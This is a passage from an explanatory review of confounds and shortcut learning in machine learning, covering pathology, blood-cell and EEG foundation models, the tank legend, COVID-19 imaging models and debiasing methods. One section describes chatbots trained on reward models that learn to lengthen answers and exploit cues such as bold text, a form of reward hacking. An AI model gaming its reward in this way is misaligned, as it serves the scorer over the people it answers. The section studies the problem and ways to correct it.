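De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, found this pattern in ten pathology foundation models. They cut 2,000 small images from slides of five cancer types, which five medical centres had supplied, and trained simple classifiers on the frozen features. They also defined a *robustness index*, which counts the 50 nearest neighbours of every image:

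R = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

An index above 1 means cancer type affects the neighbourhood more than the medical centre does. The table shows four of the models, with accuracies from a linear classifier.

| Model | Accuracy for cancer type | Accuracy for centre | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 83.0% | 99.3% | 0.74 |
| Phikon | 82.9% | 98.7% | 0.84 |
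| UNI | 71.3% | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| UNI2-h | 75.4% | 96.0% | 0.93 |

Only one of the ten, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2.

The accuracies in predicting the centre show that the models encoded it. To find out whether it also affected the answers, de Jong and colleagues checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from when a nearest-neighbour classifier got an image wrong. They used only the two cancer types for which all five centres had supplied slides, so a fifth of these neighbours would come from the image's own centre if the model's output did not depend on the centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the image.

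That is good evidence that the classifier uses the centre, but this kind of classifier can't ignore it. A linear classifier trained on the same features might rely on the centre much less. The task is also quite different from diagnosis. Each cancer type came from a different organ and the team chose patches of ordinary-looking tissue, so the classifier could succeed by recognising the organ.

### Newer pathology models and attempts to correct them

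Results from January 2025 are a poor guide to the best current models. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, measured ten models on PathoROB, a benchmark with images from 34 medical centres. PathoROB also uses a robustness index, but on different data, so its values are not comparable with those above. Phikon scored 0.48 and Phikon-v2 0.47, while Virchow2 scored 0.86 and GenBio-PathFM 0.89. But the improvement is uneven. On slides from five Dutch centres, GenBio-PathFM scored 0.86, while UNI2-h, which did best of the unmodified models on tests of practical performance, scored only 0.54.

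The Dutch slides also suggest that the scanner accounts for a large part of the hospital signature that the models detect. In Phikon-v2's features, slides from the three centres with the same scanner model formed a single cluster, while slides from the two centres with other scanners each formed their own. However, the centres may have differed in staining as well.

Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv then trained all ten models further to make them less sensitive to scanner and stain, which raised the average index from 0.72 to 0.87. Before this, Phikon-v2's features grouped the Dutch images by centre and not at all by whether they contained cancer. After the extra training, they grouped the images by cancer instead, even though none of the five centres had contributed to that training.

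Removing information about the scanner raised every model's average score on a set of 63 slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations or survival. The overall average rose from 54.9 to 56.6, which suggests that the method kept the signs of disease, whereas plain adversarial training removed them in some of the earlier experiments. The paper's headline figure, a 43% improvement in performance, is much larger because it is based on the models' ranks on three benchmarks. When several models have similar scores, a small gain can move one of them up many places. Filiot and colleagues caution that their index does not directly measure whether a prediction, such as a patient's survival, remains accurate at a new hospital.

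Pathologists have an advantage over brain researchers because they can scan the same slide on several machines. The public dataset SCORPION contains 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines. In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) used pairs of such scans to learn a correction for frozen features. The correction reduced the average distance between features of the same tissue on two scanners by 16.3% to 38.5%, so most of the distance remained.

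This fits a finding by Filiot and colleagues. In one model, the scanner's effect on the final features looked like a simple shift, but their extra training changed how well the model matched tissue across scanners at layers long before the final one. They infer that correcting only the final features can't remove the whole effect. Correcting for the scanner while training on a specific task may work better. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) added a penalty for scanner differences while training a classifier to predict a mutation in lung cancer, and reports better results across scanners with no loss of accuracy.

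### When a new scanner causes errors without a shortcut

In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) trained linear classifiers on the frozen features of 15 models to recognise five types of white blood cell. On held-out images from the training collection, the classifiers had a macro-F1 between 0.98 and 0.997. This score accounts for both missed cells and false alarms, and is averaged over the cell types. It was 34% to 72% lower on three other collections.

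The classifiers also became overconfident outside the original collection. Their confidence differed from their accuracy by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.004 on the original collection.

Every training image came from one collection, recorded on one type of scanner, so the scanner could not have helped to predict the cell type. The loss is therefore not evidence of a scanner shortcut. It could come from ordinary distribution shift, perhaps along with some other shortcut in the original collection.

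The study does weaken the argument from varied data. The DinoBloom models had been pretrained on all three of the other collections. Yet DinoBloom-L, which had the best internal score, came tenth of 15 on one of them, with a macro-F1 of 0.55. A smaller DinoBloom model came second with 0.67, so the effect of this pretraining is unclear, but it evidently didn't guarantee that a classifier trained on one collection would work on another.

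A simple correction rescales the new images' features using their own average and spread. On realistic blood samples, where one cell type (neutrophils) dominates, this lowered macro-F1 by 0.07. The average reflects the many neutrophils as well as the machine, so subtracting it removes part of the signal, much as confound regression does. Sharma and Tapadiva's alternative averages the features within each predicted cell type, then weights the types equally. It raised macro-F1 by 0.059 on average, about 61% of the gain from using the true cell types in the same correction.

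### Brain recordings: a readable dataset and a poor diagnosis

The difference between encoding a confound and using it is clearest in EEG. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) tested five EEG foundation models. Using any model's features, a linear classifier could separate recordings in a Western dataset from those in a Korean one with an AUC of 1.000. The AUC stayed the same after Zare reduced the features to 50 numbers and balanced the datasets in size. When Zare shuffled the dataset labels, it fell to about 0.5.

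On the Korean recordings, the same features were much less useful for distinguishing healthy people from people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia. The five models had AUCs of 0.527 to 0.677, while a classifier using simple, hand-designed measurements reached 0.734. In a separate test of REVE, the largest of the five, a copy with random weights did better than the pretrained version (0.667 against 0.570).

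Zare trained and tested the diagnostic classifiers on the Korean data alone, so they couldn't have predicted diagnoses by recognizing the dataset. But the perfect AUC for telling the two datasets apart suggests that a model might do this if someone pooled them and one had a higher proportion of ill people. The AUC doesn't prove that the equipment left a trace, because the datasets also differed in country, patients, diagnoses and processing.

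REVE did outperform the best simple method at detecting seizures in 23 children, with an AUC of 0.793 compared with 0.739. REVE with random weights had an AUC of 0.691. With so few patients, the advantage over the simple method could still be due to chance.

*Cross-Cohort Spectral-Temporal Dissociation in Frozen EEG Foundation-Model Representations* (2026) applied ComBat to REVE's features. Accuracy at identifying the dataset fell from 99.4% to 43.7%, below the 50% expected by chance. This may have the same cause as the below-chance results that Snoek and colleagues found. Because the correction did not account for diagnosis, it could also have removed signs of disease. The paper presents the correction only as a sensitivity analysis.

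### Does medical pretraining protect against planted confounds?

Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Source Matters*, planted confounds in images to measure directly how much models use them. They compared two sets of pretrained weights for the same network, one from ImageNet, which contains everyday photographs, and one from RadImageNet, which contains medical scans. They trained both versions further to find lung masses or a partly collapsed lung, and added a confound to a growing share of the ill patients' training images. In the test images, only healthy patients had the confound.

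The two networks performed about equally well on internal test data but differed on the reversed test. When the confound was a small tag in CT scans, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.02 for the network pretrained on ImageNet and from 0.84 to 0.22 for the one pretrained on RadImageNet. When the confound was smoothing too slight for a person to see, the AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.01 for the ImageNet network and from 0.83 to 0.60 for the RadImageNet network.

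RadImageNet's advantage was smaller, but still statistically significant, when the confound was the patient's sex. It disappeared when the confound was faint noise in chest X-rays, possibly because RadImageNet contains no X-rays. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that pretraining on photographs teaches a network to rely on cues such as letters, which help it recognise a keyboard, whereas letters on medical scans rarely correlate with any one label.

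In the CT experiments, a network pretrained on everyday photographs deteriorated about as much as one with random starting weights. Medical pretraining helped, but an AUC of 0.22 still means that the network's predictions mostly followed the tag. These were ResNet-50 networks, a design that predates current foundation models, and the largest drops occurred when every ill patient's image had the confound.

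### Answer length in human preference data

Language models have confounds too, and answer length is among the best measured. Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

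where r is the reward model's score. The chatbot then learns to write answers that score highly.

In preference data, the preferred answer tends to be the longer one. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs. A reward model that uses only length can fit this by scoring the longer answer 0.41 higher, since 1/(1 + e^(−0.41)) is about 0.6. It is right in 60% of pairs but scores the longer answer higher in all of them. Training a chatbot on that score can therefore push it to lengthen all its answers. This may help explain why such training greatly amplified a slight length skew in the data, a result that *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites from Eisenstein and colleagues.

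A longer answer often contains more of what the reader wanted. To separate the effect of length from that of content, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer. People preferred the lengthened version in 33.7% of pairs, while reward models preferred it in 60.1%. The paper then trained the models further on pairs of this kind, which vary the confound while keeping the content roughly the same. The models' preference for the longer version fell to 45.2%, closing a little over half of the gap with people, and their average scores on a standard test of reward models dropped by only about 0.9%. The same training almost eliminated the gap for unnecessary jargon.

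Other corrections resemble those for images. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists several, including preference data balanced for length and a method called ODIN, which splits the reward into a quality part and a length part and discards the latter. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines balanced sampling with a model in which

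reward = quality + ρ × length

so that the second term can absorb the effect of length during training.

These methods can remove too much. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports work by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the data and splitting the reward both weakened the link with length but also lowered overall accuracy. On questions where people preferred the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared short and long answers to school mathematics problems, where padding doesn't change whether an answer is correct. An older reward model gave the long versions higher scores, while some of the best recent ones gave them lower scores. A developer who corrected every reward model for a bias towards long answers would therefore make some current models worse.

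Length also correlates with other features of an answer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several that reward models can exploit, including the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold passages. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that if a developer corrects for only one of these cues, training shifts the chatbot towards the others.

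## Does knowing about confounds prevent them?

Most corrections start after a team has collected its data. *Awareness-based prevention* tries to keep confounds out of the data by making researchers aware of the problem through warnings, teaching and checklists, which takes less work than correcting for confounds later. Machine learning teachers have long used a story about tanks as a warning.

### The network that learned the weather

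In the usual version of the story, the US Army wanted a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. Researchers took 100 photographs of forest with tanks and 100 without. They trained the network on half of the photographs, and it classified the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned the weather. The held-out photographs had the same confound, which is why testing on them could not reveal the mistake.

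Gwern Branwen collected dozens of versions of the tank story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concludes that it probably never happened. He traces it to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. In a 2013 email, Fredkin recalled that the speaker had shown how a network could learn to detect tanks in a picture of a field. Fredkin said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. His email doesn't mention anyone checking whether it had.

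Branwen first argues that nobody can name a source. The citations lead back to Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who told the story in a 1992 article, gave no reference and called it a "legend". Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), notes that Hubert Dreyfus dropped that word when he repeated the story in a 1992 book. The versions also differ in almost every detail, including the decade, the army, and whether the cue was clouds, shadows or how the film was developed.

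The research that best fits Fredkin's memory doesn't seem to have had the flaw either. In 1964, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall described a system that recognised tanks in aerial photographs. Their processing appears to have removed overall brightness, and the photographs seem to show similar lighting. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Branwen guesses that Fredkin heard a talk about this project, and the secrecy could also have hidden a failure. Still, in half a century no one has produced a first-hand account of the failure.

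A similar mistake from the early days of neural networks has a better source. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, described a friend's machine that had learned to distinguish Bach chorales from students' compositions. Minsky noticed that the two sets of scores had different notes in one corner of the page. According to Minsky, his friend checked the data and confirmed that the machine had used this difference.

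A modern network can also repeat the tank failure if its training data is set up to cause it. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, of the company Aligned AI, took a CLIP model pretrained on a large collection of images and trained it further on images of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. The model separated the training images perfectly but failed on images in which brightness was less closely linked to tanks. The company was demonstrating its own product and gave no accuracy figures, so the result shows only that pretraining does not rule out the mistake.

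### Bubbles in the alcohol

In an account that Branwen quotes, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich describes accidentally introducing a confound into a project to recognise 54 classes of insects. The specimens were in vials of alcohol, stored in boxes sorted by class. Student workers photographed one box at a time, and therefore one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and looked different from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a saliency map showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

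Dietterich was embarrassed at having made "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". Knowing about the mistake did not prevent it, because nothing about the work looked wrong. Emptying one box before opening the next is the natural way to photograph sorted specimens, and few people would think to list bubbles as a possible confound.

He concluded, "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for!" Suppose a team has 500 specimens of each of two species and photographs 500 specimens a day for two days. If it photographs one species at a time, the day predicts the species perfectly, with a φ of 1. If it shuffles the vials first, φ will usually be within 0.06 of zero. Anything that differs only between the days, such as the lamp or the bubbles, is then almost useless for predicting the species, even if the team doesn't know about it.

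The team has to shuffle individual vials, because putting the boxes in random order would still give each species its own day. Chance also leaves larger correlations in small collections. With 1,000 specimens, the most strongly correlated of 100 unrelated properties would typically have a φ of only about 0.09, but with 30 specimens it would be close to 0.5. A small study should therefore photograph equal numbers of each class in every session and randomise the order within the session.

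### The COVID-19 models

Dietterich's case shows that a knowledgeable researcher can miss a confound, but not how often this happens. The COVID-19 pandemic was closer to a test of a whole field. Zech and colleagues published their warning about hospital shortcuts in 2018, and two years later hundreds of teams were training networks on chest images.

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for papers released between January 1 and October 3, 2020. They found 2,212, kept 415 after reading titles and abstracts, and kept 319 after reading the full texts. Of these, 61 described their methods well enough for a detailed review, and the reviewers judged none of the models in those 61 papers fit for clinical use. The other 258 were excluded for poor documentation, and some of their models may have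 been better than their descriptions.

The reviewers rated 54 of the 61 papers as having a high risk of bias in at least one area, and the remaining seven as unclear. The same faults kept recurring:

- Sixteen papers used a collection of pneumonia X-rays as controls, often without mentioning that the patients were children aged one to five. A network can separate adults with COVID-19 from small children by body size alone.
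- Many papers took the images for each diagnosis from a different source. The review cites an experiment by Maguolo and colleagues in which a network could still identify the source after they had removed the lungs from the images, with an AUC between 0.92 and nearly 1.
- Some teams used "Frankenstein" datasets, which combine other public datasets under a new name. One of these included a dataset that was already part of another component, so the same images could end up in both the training and the test data.
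- Forty-seven papers tested their models only on internal data. Of the 13 that reported an external test, one had used data that was also in its training set.

These faults show that publishing a warning is not enough to protect a field. They are weaker evidence about researchers who have absorbed the warning, because Roberts and colleagues did not ask the teams what they knew. The pandemic put pressure on everyone to publish quickly, and images of the new disease were scarce, so some teams may have known that their controls were poor but had no others. The review also has no comparable count from before 2018, so the warnings could have reduced the number of faults without eliminating them.

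#### Do checklists help?

A checklist turns general awareness of confounds into specific questions. Roberts and colleagues used two to screen papers: CLAIM, for deep learning in medical imaging, and the Radiomics Quality Score, for models built on measurements that people defined in advance. They recommend that authors and peer reviewers use such checklists.

In their own results, 89% of the 61 papers that passed the documentation screen still had a high risk of bias. The screen was lenient, requiring eight CLAIM items or 6 of the 36 points on the other scale. But even a team that fully describes its image processing and training can choose a confounded control group, such as toddlers.

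Other items on the list are more useful for finding confounds. A table of ages would have exposed those controls immediately, but 26 of the 37 deep-learning papers in the detailed review did not report the demographics of their training and test sets. Thirty did not test how sensitive their model was to changes in the data or method.

None of this evidence shows whether checklists change practice. Testing that would require comparing papers from before and after a journal introduced a checklist, or assigning some teams to use one. Roberts and colleagues themselves applied the checklists to finished papers and did not record which authors had used them.

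### A visible confound in a famous dataset

Awareness helps most with confounds that people already suspect. A team cannot tell from the training data alone which features are legitimate, so it needs outside knowledge to list possible confounds.

Even easily visible confounds can escape notice for years. ImageNet is one of the most studied image collections in machine learning. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. ResNet-50, a standard network, recognised only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% accuracy over all 1,000 classes.

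The team then added a similar watermark to every validation image. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Across all the models they tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. The effect was smaller but still present in versions of CLIP that were not trained on ImageNet, possibly because their web training images also include watermarked cartons.

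Anyone who had looked through the carton pictures could have seen the watermark. Other confounds are invisible, like the traces that remained in the photoacoustic images after correction, or the slow drift that let a network identify EEG trials. Researchers would not find these by looking at more examples.

### Correcting one shortcut can strengthen another

An incomplete list of known confounds can also do harm. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset in which a network has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each vehicle appears in front of a city or country background, next to an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the label in 95% of training pictures (φ = 0.9).

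The researchers then corrected for one or both confounds. One method was group DRO, which minimises the loss in the group where it is highest, and another removed pictures until the groups were the same size. The table shows accuracy on test pictures with the same correlations as the training data, followed by how many percentage points accuracy fell when only the background or only the object was misleading.

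| Training | Confound corrected | Accuracy | Lost to background | Lost to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| Dropping pictures | Background | 92.6% | None | 36.4 |
| Dropping pictures | Object | 93.1% | 60.2 | None |
| Dropping pictures | Both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 |

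Each correction for a single confound greatly increased reliance on the other. In the worst case, the loss due to the background became 3.9 times as large as with ordinary training. This may be because balancing the object discards about 90% of the pictures, and the background still matches the label in 95% of the rest. The network then has far fewer pictures from which to learn what a truck looks like, but the background is as reliable a shortcut as before. Balancing both confounds leaves only about 1% of the pictures, which probably explains the low accuracy in the last row.

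Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a simple linear model. If a feature matches the label with probability p, its strength is

s = log(p / (1 − p))

The model classifies a picture correctly if the combined strength of the true feature and the uncorrected confounds that agree with the label exceeds the combined strength of the uncorrected confounds that disagree. Suppose the vehicle has a strength of 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5, meaning they match the label about 88%, 95% and 92% of the time.

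| Correction | Only the background misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 2.5 − 3 = 1.5 | 2 − 2.5 − 3 = −3.5 |
| Object | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Object and background | 2 | 2 |

A positive total means a correct answer. Before any correction, the object offset the misleading background. Correcting for the object removes that offset, so the model now misclassifies a picture it used to get right. The worst total still improves, from −3.5 to −1, and Alavi proves that in this model correcting another confound never lowers accuracy in the worst-off group. The same pattern appears in UrbanCars, where accuracy on pictures with both confounds misleading rose from about 28% with ordinary training to between 31% and 57% with the four single corrections in the table.

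Correcting for only some confounds does more damage on some data than on others. On real bird photographs, Alavi found that correcting for the background reduced accuracy by only 3.8 points on pictures with a misleading watermark, while accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. But with eight strong artificial confounds, correcting for four reduced accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only some of the other four were misleading.

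Knowing about more confounds does help. Li and colleagues' own method, which trains a separate final layer for each known type of shortcut, reduced the losses on UrbanCars to 2.1 and 2.7 points with an accuracy of 96.7%. But researchers must specify every type in advance. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds that researchers mostly check whether a corrected model still uses the shortcut they targeted. This check would not detect that the model had switched to another shortcut.

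Software can suggest confounds to add to the list. Alavi's method compares pictures that a model gets wrong with those it gets right most confidently, uses other AI models to describe the difference, and tests each suspected confound by editing it. It correctly identified the background as a confound in a standard set of bird pictures. But with AI-generated edits, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose only from 74.1% to 80.0%, compared with 93.5% with exact background swaps. Many of the generated edits had not changed the type of background.

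### Are serious failures rare?

Branwen thinks the tank story exaggerates the danger. He lists real cases of confounds, including Dietterich's, but argues that networks often work well outside the setting they were trained in. If confounds regularly ruined systems in use, he argues, people would have plenty of real examples and would not need a legend. He adds that researchers caught most of his real cases with ordinary held-out data. In a competition to identify fish from photographs, for instance, a network could predict the species from the boat, and its failure on the competition's validation set exposed the problem.

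He also cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, who trained classifiers on one image collection and tested them on another. A car classifier's score fell from 57% to 36%, a large loss but far from a complete failure. The ImageNet watermark also partly supports him. It strongly affected one class in a thousand, and the models remained useful for pictures without a watermark.

The COVID-19 review is evidence against Branwen's claim, but it covers published research, and his claim is mainly about systems in use. They could both be right if most flawed models are never deployed. But his argument from the lack of examples is weak for medicine, because a hospital would notice that a diagnostic model relies on the scanner only if it compared the model's answers with confirmed diagnoses, separately for each scanner.

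Branwen also argues that the problem tends to limit itself, because a model in use makes errors that become counterexamples for its next round of training. This is plausible. In the two-scanner example, a model that relied only on the scanner would be wrong about exactly the patients who break the pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that 50 well-chosen pictures removed most of a network's reliance on an artificial mark.

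But a system can correct itself only if someone discovers its errors and records the right answers. If the model classifies an ill patient on scanner B as healthy, the patient may go home without further tests. The next training set would include that patient as another healthy person from scanner B, which would strengthen the correlation between scanner B and good health. A missed diagnosis can stay hidden for years, whereas an army would soon notice that its tank detector failed in sunshine. Branwen gives no measurements of how often systems correct themselves.

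Dietterich's project offers some support to both sides. Knowing about confounds did not keep the bubbles out of the photographs, but the team checked a saliency map and found them. This worked because bubbles have a location in the image, unlike brightness or a scanner's noise.

### Measures that do not depend on foresight

Randomisation belongs to a group of measures that work, at least partly, against confounds nobody has thought of.

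| Measure | What the team must know in advance | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random order of recording | Which samples it will record | Ill people may still differ from healthy ones in age or treatment |
| Balanced enrolment | Which devices, sites or traits to balance | Unrecorded traits may still correlate with the label |
| Blinding | Who could treat the classes differently | The classes may still have different devices or dates |
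| External test | Where to find independent data | The same confound may be present there |

A team can balance enrolment across two devices without knowing how their images differ. It needs to know only that it has two devices, and to record equal numbers of ill and healthy people on each. Balancing prevents a model from using any trace of the device to predict illness, as it appeared to do in the photoacoustic study.

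*Blinding* means that the people who record or assess the samples don't know the labels. It prevents an operator from, for example, taking more care over patients than over controls. Roberts and colleagues found that in four of the 61 COVID-19 papers, the people who assessed the features for the model knew each patient's outcome. In several others, the diagnosis was based on the same images that the model had to classify. But blinding alone would not have prevented the confound in the insect project, because students who didn't know the insects' names would still have photographed one box at a time.

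Researchers can randomise when and on which device they record someone, but not whether that person is ill. Anything that comes with the illness, such as a patient's age or a chest tube, stays in the data however carefully they plan the sessions. To deal with these confounds, researchers also have to know about them and consider who is in the sample. The case for randomising and balancing rests mostly on probability theory and experiments like the photoacoustic one. Neither Dietterich's account nor the COVID-19 review compares teams that randomised with teams that only knew about the risk of confounds.

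About half of the COVID-19 papers used public images that others had already collected, so it was too late to randomise the recordings. An external test is then the main safeguard that doesn't require a list of suspected confounds. Roberts and colleagues suggest running the model on X-rays from before the pandemic, which requires no new patients. Any positive result must be false, whatever cue caused it. These X-rays should come from the hospitals and machines that supplied the positive cases. If they come from the source of the healthy controls, a model that has learned only to recognise the source will pass.
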